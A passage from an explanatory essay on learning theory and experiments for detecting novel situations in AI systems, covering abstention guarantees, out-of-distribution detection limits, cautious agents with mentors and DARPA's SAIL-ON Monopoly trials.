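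Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is equivalent to an intermediate model called reliable learning, in the sense that an efficient method for either yields an efficient method for the other. In reliable learning, one type of error must almost disappear. A spam filter, for example, might have to let almost every genuine message through while catching nearly as much spam as the best filter in the class that never discards a genuine message. Slice-and-Dice needs only a reliable learner, whereas Rejectron needs an agnostic one.

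Two simple kinds of rule give evidence that the three levels differ. A conjunction requires several conditions at once, such as "the surface is clear, the mug is upright and the tank is full". Conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary setting because the learner can keep the conditions that held in every positive example and drop the rest. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conjunctions. Finding such a DNF learner is a long-standing open problem. A parity rule depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on. Parities are PQ-learnable, but nobody has found an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels.

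| | Conjunctions | Parities |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary (PAC) learning** | Efficient | Efficient |
| **PQ and reliable learning** | At least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas | Efficient |
| **Agnostic learning** | At least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas | No efficient method known |

For conjunctions, a system can easily learn to answer well on familiar inputs, while learning when to abstain on unfamiliar ones appears to be hard. This counts against the idea that a detector is easy to add to a working system, but it doesn't show that acting well in novel situations is easier than detecting them. The table omits answering everywhere under arbitrary shift because no amount of computation makes it possible.

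Noticing that the whole environment has changed can be as hard computationally as judging each input. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner looks at a set of new examples and either rejects the whole set or accepts it and supplies a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution must be at most ε. If the new distribution is the same as the old, it must accept with high probability. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that TDS learning is computationally equivalent to PQ learning, in which the learner judges each input, when the training distribution can be anything.

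Their proof turns a TDS learner into one that judges single inputs. If the TDS learner accepts the new data, its classifier is already accurate there and the system can answer everything. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of new examples from a batch of familiar ones. If replacing the familiar examples in a batch of 1,000 with new ones, one at a time, lowers the probability of acceptance by 50 percentage points in total, at least one replacement must lower it by 0.05 points or more. That step provides a very weak test for a single example.

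The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain far more new data than training data. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, it uses that learner's classifier. The remaining regions contain almost no new data, so wrong answers there add little to the overall error. In general, therefore, an alarm for the whole environment is no easier to learn efficiently than a decision about each input.

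Abstaining becomes much easier if the training data have a convenient structure. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, studied halfspaces, rules that compute a weighted sum of an input's features and compare it with a cutoff. If the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the multi-dimensional bell curve, their PQ learner runs in time polynomial in the number of features for any fixed ε. Earlier TDS algorithms could reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift. The new versions tolerate a shift of about the same size as the error they allow.

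Membership queries are another way around the difficulty. Klivans and colleagues let the learner request the correct label for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data. With these queries, halfspaces become efficiently PQ-learnable for any training distribution. In the simplest case, the learner uses the answers to estimate the rule's weights closely. If inputs and weights have length 1 and the estimate is within γ/3 of the true weights, the weighted sum for any input is off by at most γ/3, so the learner can safely answer wherever the estimated sum is at least 2γ/3 from the cutoff. As in the dose example, it abstains near the boundary between answers and may answer far from the training data.

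### Whether the DNF barrier still stands

The ordering depends on DNF formulas and noisy parities being hard to learn, and another well-known hardness assumption has recently come into question. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer.

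The case for DNF hardness uses a different assumption, that no efficient algorithm can refute random k-SAT formulas, meaning certify that random collections of logical constraints have no solution. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) cites a proof that an efficient DNF learner would give such an algorithm. Even a confirmed disproof of the earlier hypothesis would not supply a DNF learner, because an algorithm can beat exhaustive search and still be far too slow to count as efficient.

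The barrier seems to have held so far. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (April 2026) gives the running time of the best known algorithm for arbitrary distributions as 2 to the power of O(n^(1/3)), where n is the number of variables. Nobody had improved on it in over two decades. Ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps for 1,000 variables but 2^100 for a million. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues found a much faster algorithm in *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks*, but it needs membership queries and formulas whose conjunctions all have the same length. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results that an internal OpenAI model produced, listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science on 7 October 2026, and none of their titles mentions DNF learning. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still treated noisy parities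 as an open problem in September.

A fast DNF learner would remove the evidence that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning. It wouldn't show that conjunctions are PQ-learnable, because the known proof only turns a PQ learner for conjunctions into a DNF learner. The equivalence of PQ, TDS and reliable learning does not depend on either open problem.

### Learning when to stop acting

An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a classifier's, because each action affects what the agent encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert and may stop partway through a task. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment. It also has recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these show only the situations. For example, a driving system might train on cars that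 log every steering command, then prepare for another city using only dashcam footage.

The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with a class of policies, which are rules that assign an action to each situation. It keeps the policies that match all of the expert's recorded actions, then picks one to run and a small set of others as validators. At each step, it compares the validators' actions with those of the running policy and stops at the first disagreement.

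Using every remaining policy as a validator would make the system stop too often, since some policy that fits the recordings may disagree in almost any situation. With too few validators, the system could depart from what the expert would do before any of them disagreed. Goel, Pei and Wang showed that a small number is enough. Suppose someone draws 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. By symmetry, the challenger has at most a 1% chance of disagreeing with the running policy before any of the 99 validators does. The expert's policy isn't drawn at random, but the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some way of choosing validators gives the same guarantee against every policy in the pool, including the expert's. The number of validators needed depends on the tolerated failure rate and the required confidence, not on the length of the task or the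 number of policies.

The guarantee has two parts. Completeness means that the system stops early in the training environment with probability at most ε. Soundness means that in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost up to the same stopping rule by at most ε. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, n recordings of each kind give a stopping rate and a relative excess cost of roughly

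√(log |Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and the excess cost is a share of the largest possible cost of a task. Halving both quantities takes about four times as many recordings. Squaring the number of policies only doubles log |Π|, so it doubles the number of recordings. The length of the task does not appear in the formula, although it can enter through the largest possible cost or through a larger class of policies. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would take about H² times as many recordings for a task of H steps, or 10,000 times as many for 100 steps.

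If policies may choose actions at random, a single disagreement between them is weaker evidence, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. This takes more data. Goel, Pei and Wang proved that even for one-step tasks, the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, so halving ε multiplies this minimum by eight.

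The basic guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is in the class. If it isn't, the guarantee weakens gradually, depending on how closely the best policy in the class matches the expert in both the old and new environments. The recordings from the new environment contain no actions, so they can't be used to check how well any policy matches the expert there. The dose system had the same problem at 5.0 milligrams, where it could not have learned from its data that the true rule was not a threshold.

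Soundness also covers only the costs incurred before the system stops. Goel, Pei and Wang give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard. If it stopped in a traffic lane instead and another car hit it, the collision would not add to the measured cost. In a second version of the problem, the expert takes over when the system stops, and costs count until the task ends. The guarantee then rules out most cases in which the system hands over the car too late for the expert to save it, but it requires an expert who can take control immediately.

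### Asking a mentor, or doing nothing

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied an agent that has no recordings of the new situation. The agent meets situations one after another and can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over its whole run. Small risks therefore add up. With a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

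Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help in a constant share of situations or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, where no mistake is irreparable, and an action that the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as good in similar situations. Under these assumptions, they gave an algorithm whose performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the share of situations in which it asks for help approaches zero.

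The algorithm acts without asking only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. It therefore relies on the distance between situations as well as on a class of policies, and it would ask about the 5.0-milligram dose. It is vulnerable where small differences matter a lot. The new machine in the factory would violate the assumption about similar situations, because it looks like ordinary equipment but calls for different behaviour.

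Sarah Liaw and Plaut published a second result, for agents with no mentor, at the AISTATS conference in 2026. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or carries out its task. The reward for acting has an upper limit but no lower one, so a single action can do unlimited damage. Their algorithm acts only in a trusted region of inputs and stops acting where the evidence already shows harm. Over time, its average reward approaches the best that any choice between acting and abstaining could achieve.

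This result needs stronger assumptions than the one with a mentor. Similar inputs must have similar rewards for acting. The inputs must also be independent draws from a fixed distribution, so an input can be new to the agent, but the world that produces the inputs can't change. Abstaining must always be possible and never do harm. A robot that can set down whatever it is carrying may meet that condition, but a car in fast traffic does not.

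Each of these guarantees relies on something to make up for the missing knowledge about a novel situation. PQ learning, TDS learning and SeqRejectron use samples of the new conditions, so they suit a planned move to another hospital or city. The coffee robot's developer would have to film kitchens with vases in advance, and someone who had thought of that could also have asked the owner about vases. The 2025 algorithm relies on a mentor who can advise on anything and answers before the agent has to act. Liaw and Plaut's agent has neither samples nor a mentor, so it depends on having a harmless way to do nothing. None of the results shows how an agent with only its training data and no safe fallback could respond well to an unknown unknown.

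### From detecting to answering, and from answering to judging

Another kind of theorem compares two tasks by showing how to turn a solution of one into a solution of the other. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) does this for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust around an ordinary input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x.

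Tramèr proved that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. The new classifier runs the detector on an altered input and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds for an alteration of at most ε/2, because the original x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted input that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector labels accepted inputs correctly within that distance. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

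The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. Both conversions can require a computationally infeasible search, so detection might still take much less computation than classification. But converting a detector into a classifier needs no additional training data. So if robust classification at ε/2 takes a large amount of data, robust detection at ε does too, even though a detector can answer "reject".

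The proof assumes that every altered input has the same right answer as the original, which is often false of novel situations. Given a picture of the surface with a vase on it, a search for the nearest picture that the detector accepts might return the same surface without the vase. The robot would then carry on as if the vase weren't there and break it. Tramèr's theorem therefore doesn't show that a good vase detector contains the knowledge needed to handle vases. The theorem is more relevant to small changes that don't affect the right action, such as slightly different light. If a detector reliably caught every such change that would mislead the robot, it would hold enough information for the robot to act correctly under changes half as large.

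Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proved a bound that goes from generating answers to judging them, in their 2025 paper on why language models hallucinate. They divide plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judging task presents a valid output from the training distribution half the time and a random error the other half, and asks which it is. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts an output as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

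generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the outputs above the cutoff. Suppose the judge is wrong 20% of the time, there are 1,000 times as many possible errors as valid outputs, and δ is 1%. The model then generates errors at least 38.9% of the time.

If the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each of those errors has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the judge also rejects three tenths of the valid outputs, the model puts at least three tenths of its probability, less δ, below that cutoff. Valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, and the rest falls on errors that the judge rejects. Twice the judging error is the sum of the two misjudged shares, here 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

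It follows that a model that generates few errors and has a small δ must also be able to judge validity well. The bound does not imply the converse, since a model that can judge validity well may still be unable to produce a valid answer. This fits the intuition that checking is no harder than answering.

However, judging validity is a different task from recognising novelty. A question about an obscure person's birthday can look familiar even though the model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one, while a sum that nobody has written down before may be easy to check. The bound also describes outputs under the training distribution, so it gives no error rate for questions from a different distribution. The bound does not imply that a model must make things up. A model that answers "I don't know" far more often than its training text did has a large δ, which can lower the bound to zero.

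## Why familiar data cannot teach every kind of novelty

The algorithms with guarantees for novel situations relied on extra help, such as unlabelled samples of the new conditions or a mentor to ask. Developers fit most published detectors to the training data alone, without such help, as the coffee robot's developer might do with footage of clear kitchens. Such a detector depends on a guess about how novel inputs will differ from familiar ones, and each common scoring method is based on a different guess.

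### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is a classifier's confidence. An image classifier gives a probability to each class it knows, and the detector flags a picture if the highest probability is low. This method assumes that the classifier will be less confident about novel pictures than familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that this assumption fails for many pictures of both kinds. Many familiar photographs show several things at once, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, so more than one label is plausible and confidence can be low. Confidence scores separated such photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%, where guessing scores 50%. Many novel pictures also receive high confidence. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pictures, scores of this type let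 through more than 60% of novel ones on average.

Another method measures distance between internal representations. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. The developer records the features of the training pictures and scores a new picture by how far its features lie from those of the nearest class. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The method fails if the network gives a novel object the same features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Features unrelated to the novelty also make detection worse. Keeping only the most useful directions raised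 the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the novel pictures. The best directions for one collection also made detection worse on others.

Likelihood methods train a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flag the improbable ones. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model gave low probabilities to the words that occurred. However, improbable inputs are not necessarily novel, and a better estimate of probability can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A model that has learned the familiar curve perfectly gives a familiar −2.5 a lower probability than a novel 2, because −2.5 is further from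 0. Its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far to the left, gives larger numbers lower probabilities. Because novel numbers tend to be larger in this example, its AUROC is 92%. The best way to tell the two kinds of number apart is to compare each number's probabilities under both curves, but the training data reveal only the familiar curve.

Ensemble methods, a practical relative of the "Knows What It Knows" rule, train several models and flag the inputs for which their predictions differ. This works where the training data allow more than one answer, but the models may also give the same answer for an input unlike anything in training, just as all the remaining thresholds did for a dose of 5 milligrams. More training data can make this problem worse. Li and colleagues used a statistical approximation to a large ensemble to classify pictures of aeroplanes, dogs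 and trucks. As they added familiar pictures, the plausible models converged, and detection worsened towards the level of a single model.

### Why new classes can look familiar

Li and colleagues trace most of these failures to what a classifier learns. Training on cats and dogs rewards features that distinguish cats from dogs, but not features that distinguish animals from aeroplanes. If pointed shapes are a good sign of a cat, the classifier may label an aeroplane with pointed wings as a cat with high confidence. The detector computes its score from the classifier's features, which may not contain the information needed to recognise the aeroplane as novel.

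To measure how much information was missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel pictures, although a real detector would have no novel pictures to train on. On a difficult collection of new classes, the classifier's error was still more than 5% with the largest network they tested, which had trained on internet-scale data. A more flexible classifier might have reduced that error. Results improved only slowly as networks got larger, and the best practical detector still did much worse than the classifier trained on novel pictures.

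Training a network on examples of novelty helps only if later novelties resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In a second experiment, they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outside pictures. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in altered form fell by more than 10%.

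That loss reflects a conflict between the two tasks. A developer who wants the coffee robot to behave well under any light trains its network so that light does not affect the output, which means the output cannot be used to tell whether the light has changed. A detector can avoid this conflict by using its own features. Li and colleagues criticize detectors that reuse a network built for another purpose, but they do not consider detection hopeless in principle, since a dog plainly looks different from a truck.

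### What the learnability theorems rule out

Learning theory asks whether any method could do better with the same data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, analysed a learner that sees examples of familiar inputs only. After training, a share α of all inputs comes from a distribution of novel ones, and the learner knows neither α nor that distribution. For a detector h, let R_in(h) be its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out(h) the share of novel inputs that it passes. Its overall risk is

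R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

Detection is learnable if, with more and more examples, the learner's risk approaches the lowest that any detector in its class could achieve, whichever of the permitted distributions it faces. Fang and colleagues proved that this is possible only under what they call the linear condition:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1.

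Each minimum is the lowest value that detectors in the class can approach. The condition is necessary because the training data do not depend on α, so the learner must choose one detector for all values of α. Almost only R_in matters when novelty is very rare, and almost only R_out matters when nearly everything is novel, so that detector must come close to the best possible value of both.

The condition fails when the distributions of familiar and novel pictures overlap. Suppose that in 30% of novel situations the vase stands just outside the camera's view, and that 10% of familiar pictures look identical to the pictures from those situations. A detector that flags these pictures halts the robot in 10% of familiar situations, while one that lets them through misses 30% of novel situations. If no other pictures overlap, the risks are as follows.

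| Share of novel situations (α) | Risk if the detector flags the shared pictures | Risk if it passes them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% |

No choice brings the risk to zero, even if the developer knows in advance how common novelty will be (α). Knowing α would show which choice is better, but the developer cannot learn it from the familiar pictures. Fang and colleagues proved that if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any class that contains more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and novel.

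Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors of limited capacity, the problem generally remains even when no input can be both familiar and novel, although the same limit is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification. They left open whether their result depended on that limit. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri removed the limit and let the learner collect any number of examples before stopping, and detection could still fail.

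Suppose familiar inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 outside one tiny gap, and the novel input falls inside that gap. However many examples the learner has, there are spaces between them, and the gap could be in any of those spaces. A detector that accepts numbers in the spaces may miss the novel one, while a detector that flags them will also flag nearly every familiar number it meets later, because new numbers almost never exactly match earlier examples. Collecting more examples makes the spaces smaller, but the gap could still be small enough to fit inside one.

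Garov and Chaudhuri proved that if a fraction α of inputs is novel, every learning method has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) in some case without overlap. If 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%. A detector that never flags anything has a risk of 10%, so in the worst case training lowers the risk by at most one percentage point. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, and suggest that the real distributions may have convenient properties or that typical cases may be easier than the worst one.

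### What a restriction on novelty buys

Some of those properties are enough to guarantee detection. If every novel input lies further than a known distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can pass whatever is within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, because no novel input is that close to a training example. False alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri worked out which other restrictions help.

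| What the developer may assume | Method that works | Can the developer fix a sufficient number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never overlap | None in every case | No |
| A distance of more than τ separates them | Pass inputs within τ of an example | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate | Pass inputs near examples, or in regions of high estimated density | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
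| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex, with inputs spread through it rather than concentrated on its edge | Pass inputs that lie between examples | No, with two or more features |

Even when a finite number of examples is enough, that number can be impractically large. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly through a cube that is divided into cells one-tenth as wide. With three features there are 1,000 cells to fill, and with twenty there are 10^20.

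Fang and colleagues found a general form of the requirement that applies when the number of familiar distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, one detector comes close to the best possible result on it and on every novel distribution the developer allows for. Allowing for fewer kinds of novelty makes this condition easier to meet. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally.

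All these restrictions are claims about inputs nobody has seen. In the factory, measuring the distance between pictures might work for the open emergency exit, but the new machine would lie well within τ of ordinary equipment. To choose a different measure that puts the machine far away, the developer would need to know how the machine differs from that equipment.

### Caution about dangers that nobody has named

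A danger that the developer has thought of but cannot assess, such as the vase after someone has mentioned it, is a known unknown. The developer can list it and test for it, but cannot do the same for unknown unknowns, which are dangers the developer has not thought of. A detector that relies on a restriction can still catch some of these, but only the ones that satisfy the restriction.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) showed that an agent can avoid such dangers without anyone naming them. Their agent considers a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates the probability of each with experience. At every step, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case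 expected reward across these models. The agent sometimes lets a mentor act instead, and does so more often when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more reward.

Suppose E is the event that the robot breaks something its owner treasures, and that this has never happened. One of the agent's hypotheses exactly matches the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, this hypothesis predicts as well as the truth, so experience can't lower its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, it stays in the set. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor. The same argument applies to every event that corresponds to a hypothesis in the set, whether or not the designers thought of it.

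Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its existence, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world-model and c is the initial probability of the pessimistic copy divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, since the agent would then start with a much higher probability for the truth.

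Despite this caution, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. But these results need strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's hypotheses, and a program within set limits on time and memory must be able to recognise E. The mentor must not cause E, because the theorem covers only the agent's own actions. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and they offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

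The agent avoids harmless new events as readily as dangerous ones. At the same level of pessimism, a robot might refuse to open a new brand of milk until the mentor had opened one. Cohen and Hutter's result therefore shows that a system can be cautious without a list of dangers, but it still relies on the mentor to distinguish harmful new events from harmless ones.

### Which differences matter

A detector without a mentor has to solve that problem itself. As with the vase and the chipped mug, picking out the differences that matter takes some of the knowledge needed to act well. This is the most serious objection to the idea that detection is easier. The problem arises with almost every input. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test pictures almost never lie between the training pictures in the mathematical sense, so only the training pictures themselves are unambiguously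 familiar.

In a second test of their runway detectors, Dario and colleagues altered the landing pictures with noise, fog, blur and brightness changes at three strengths, and counted how often the runway-finding network went wrong. The table compares their detector based on picture statistics, such as brightness and saturation, with the one based on the network's internal activity. Each figure is a share of all the pictures in its row.

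| Pictures | Network errors | Picture statistics: errors caught | Picture statistics: false alarms | Internal activity: errors caught | Internal activity: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test set | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Dense fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

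The first detector flagged nearly every picture with slight noise as abnormal, although the network still handled about two thirds of them correctly. Frosted blur caused more errors than slight noise, but it changed the picture statistics so little that the detector missed most of those errors. The detector therefore responded to the size of certain changes in the picture, regardless of their effect on the landing system. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for altered pictures because such conditions are rare in practice, but that reasoning does not hold for a system that encounters harmless novelties every day.

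### Making errors the target

Guérin and colleagues, who want detectors graded on the errors they catch, call the set of inputs that a model f handles correctly its model scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer. This differs from a system's scope as its developers define it, since a model can fail on inputs it was built for and succeed on others. A perfect out-of-model-scope detector flags an input if and only if it lies outside D_f. It would pass a brightened picture of a cat that the classifier still recognised, and flag an ordinary one that the classifier took for an aeroplane. Two models trained on the same data would need different detectors if they made different mistakes.

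Guérin and colleagues compared six novelty detectors in 54 combinations of image collection and network. The collections included new classes, altered pictures and adversarial attacks. They ranked the detectors once by the usual test, which measures how well they recognise pictures from outside the training distribution, and once by how well they caught the network's errors. The rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors. The usual test did not show this advantage, so a developer who relied on it could choose the wrong detector.

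The new target was also a reason to change how detectors are trained. Developers usually fit a detector to all of the training data, including the inputs that the model gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these tended to have unusual features, which widened the range that Outside-the-Box accepted. When Guérin and colleagues left such pictures out, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct. This small gain required no new data.

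A detector designed to catch errors can still miss most of them. The internal-activity detector in the runway experiment was designed this way, and on the unaltered test set it caught about as many errors as the picture statistics did, with less than half the false alarms. But with slight noise, it caught only about one error in eight. It relied on features from the same network that the noise had disturbed.

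*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more direct check of relevance. Engineers first identify the meaningful features inside the network that its final estimate relies on. In operation, the monitor discards an estimate if those features are absent, even if the picture looks normal and the network's confidence is high. A change in the light doesn't trigger the monitor as long as the features are still present. But the check detects only missing features, and the coffee robot's problem is an added object. With a vase on the surface, the mug and the ingredients are still there, so a monitor that looked only for them would let the robot continue.

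### Whether relevance takes less knowledge than conduct

How much knowledge error detection requires depends partly on how many answers the system can give. If a model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", perfect out-of-model-scope detection is no easier than answering correctly, because the developer could reverse every flagged answer and always be right. If the system chooses among 1,000 actions and only one is right, a flag rules out one action and leaves 999, so a perfect detector could exist without anyone knowing the right action.

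A real detector can also work with less information, because it may flag inputs that the system would have handled well. It only has to recognise that a difference might matter. A pharmacy assistant who sees two unfamiliar medicines on one prescription can suspect an interaction and call the pharmacist without knowing whether there is one or what dose would be safe. Similarly, the coffee robot could halt for any unfamiliar object within reach of its arm and ignore changes in the light. It would have to distinguish objects from changes in light, but it would not need information about the owner's attitude to vases. It would still halt for the new milk carton, so the developer would accept more false alarms in exchange for a simpler detector.

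The relevance objection therefore does not show that detecting novelty always takes as much knowledge as acting well. It is strongest where important and trivial differences look alike. To single out the new machine in the factory, the robot would have to know that another AI calls for different treatment, which is already a large part of knowing how to behave around it. Flagging every unfamiliar machine would take less knowledge, but the robot would still have to recognise that this one was unfamiliar.

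Even the rough rule about objects and light is not in the footage of clear kitchens. The developer has to supply the rule, or the system has to learn it from broader data. Either way, it will have exceptions that the developer did not foresee, such as the glow of a fire, which a robot would miss if it ignored every change in the light.

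## Experiments that measured detection and performance together

To find out whether noticing a change helps an agent cope with it, researchers have to score the same agent on both. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a programme that did this, called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Evaluators changed a task's rules or surroundings partway through a trial, without telling the agent, and left the change in place until the trial ended. The teams that built the agents did not know what the changes would be. One group of scores measured whether and how soon an agent reported a change, and another measured how well it performed afterwards.

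An agent in such a trial faces the same change many times and can learn from its failures. It can therefore score well for coping even if it does badly at first, which matters for systems that must not fail even once.

### Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played Monopoly in the programme. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents, and a change to the game was introduced in one of them. Class changes added new kinds of things, such as a new type of property or action. Attribute changes altered values such as rents or the mortgage rate. Representation changes altered where properties were on the board or which colour sets they belonged to.

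The detection score was the percentage of trials in which the agent reported the change after it had happened and raised no false alarm before it. The official score for coping was the agent's win rate after the change divided by a baseline agent's win rate before it, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give the win rates themselves. Before any change, their agent won 76.5% of its four-player games, compared with an even share of 25%.

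| Type of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class** | Detected 40%, won 71.1% | Detected 46.7%, won 64.9% | Detected 48%, won 28.9% |
| **Attribute** | Detected 90.3%, won 70.5% | Detected 90%, won 94.4% | Detected 75%, won 61.5% |
| **Representation** | Detected 52%, won 75.0% | Detected 32%, won 78.1% | Detected 32%, won 81.6% |

With hard representation changes, the agent had one of its two lowest detection scores but won more games than before any change. With hard class changes, its detection score was higher, but it won little more than an even share of games. The best competitor detected 24% of hard class changes, half the agent's score, and won 43.2% of games, more than the agent did. Across the nine conditions, the correlation between the agent's detection and performance scores is only about 0.17.

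A trial counts as a detection failure if the agent raises a false alarm before the real change, even if it then spots that change immediately. The agent that scored 32% may therefore have noticed the change in some of the other 68% of trials. It still won most of its games in the trials where its reports were wrong or missing. It won 81.6% of its games overall, so even if it won every game in the trials it got right, it must have won about 73% in the others, assuming that each trial contributed a similar number of games.

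The agent's design suggests how it managed this. It looks only one move ahead and gives the resulting position s a value:

V(s) = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly gain.

Assets are the agent's unmortgaged properties. Short-term rent is what the agent expects to collect minus what it expects to pay over the next five turns, and long-term rent is the same balance over five circuits of the board. Monopoly gain is an estimate of what the agent could earn by completing and developing a colour set. The formula contains few fixed numbers and takes quantities such as rents from the current game. The simulator supplies some of these directly, so the next calculation can use the new figure if a rent changes. The agent estimates hidden quantities, such as the odds of the dice, and updates its estimates from the outcomes it observes.

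The formula may be unable to represent a new type of property or action. That would explain why hard class changes lowered performance so much even when the agent detected them. The evaluators kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check this explanation.

### Angry Birds

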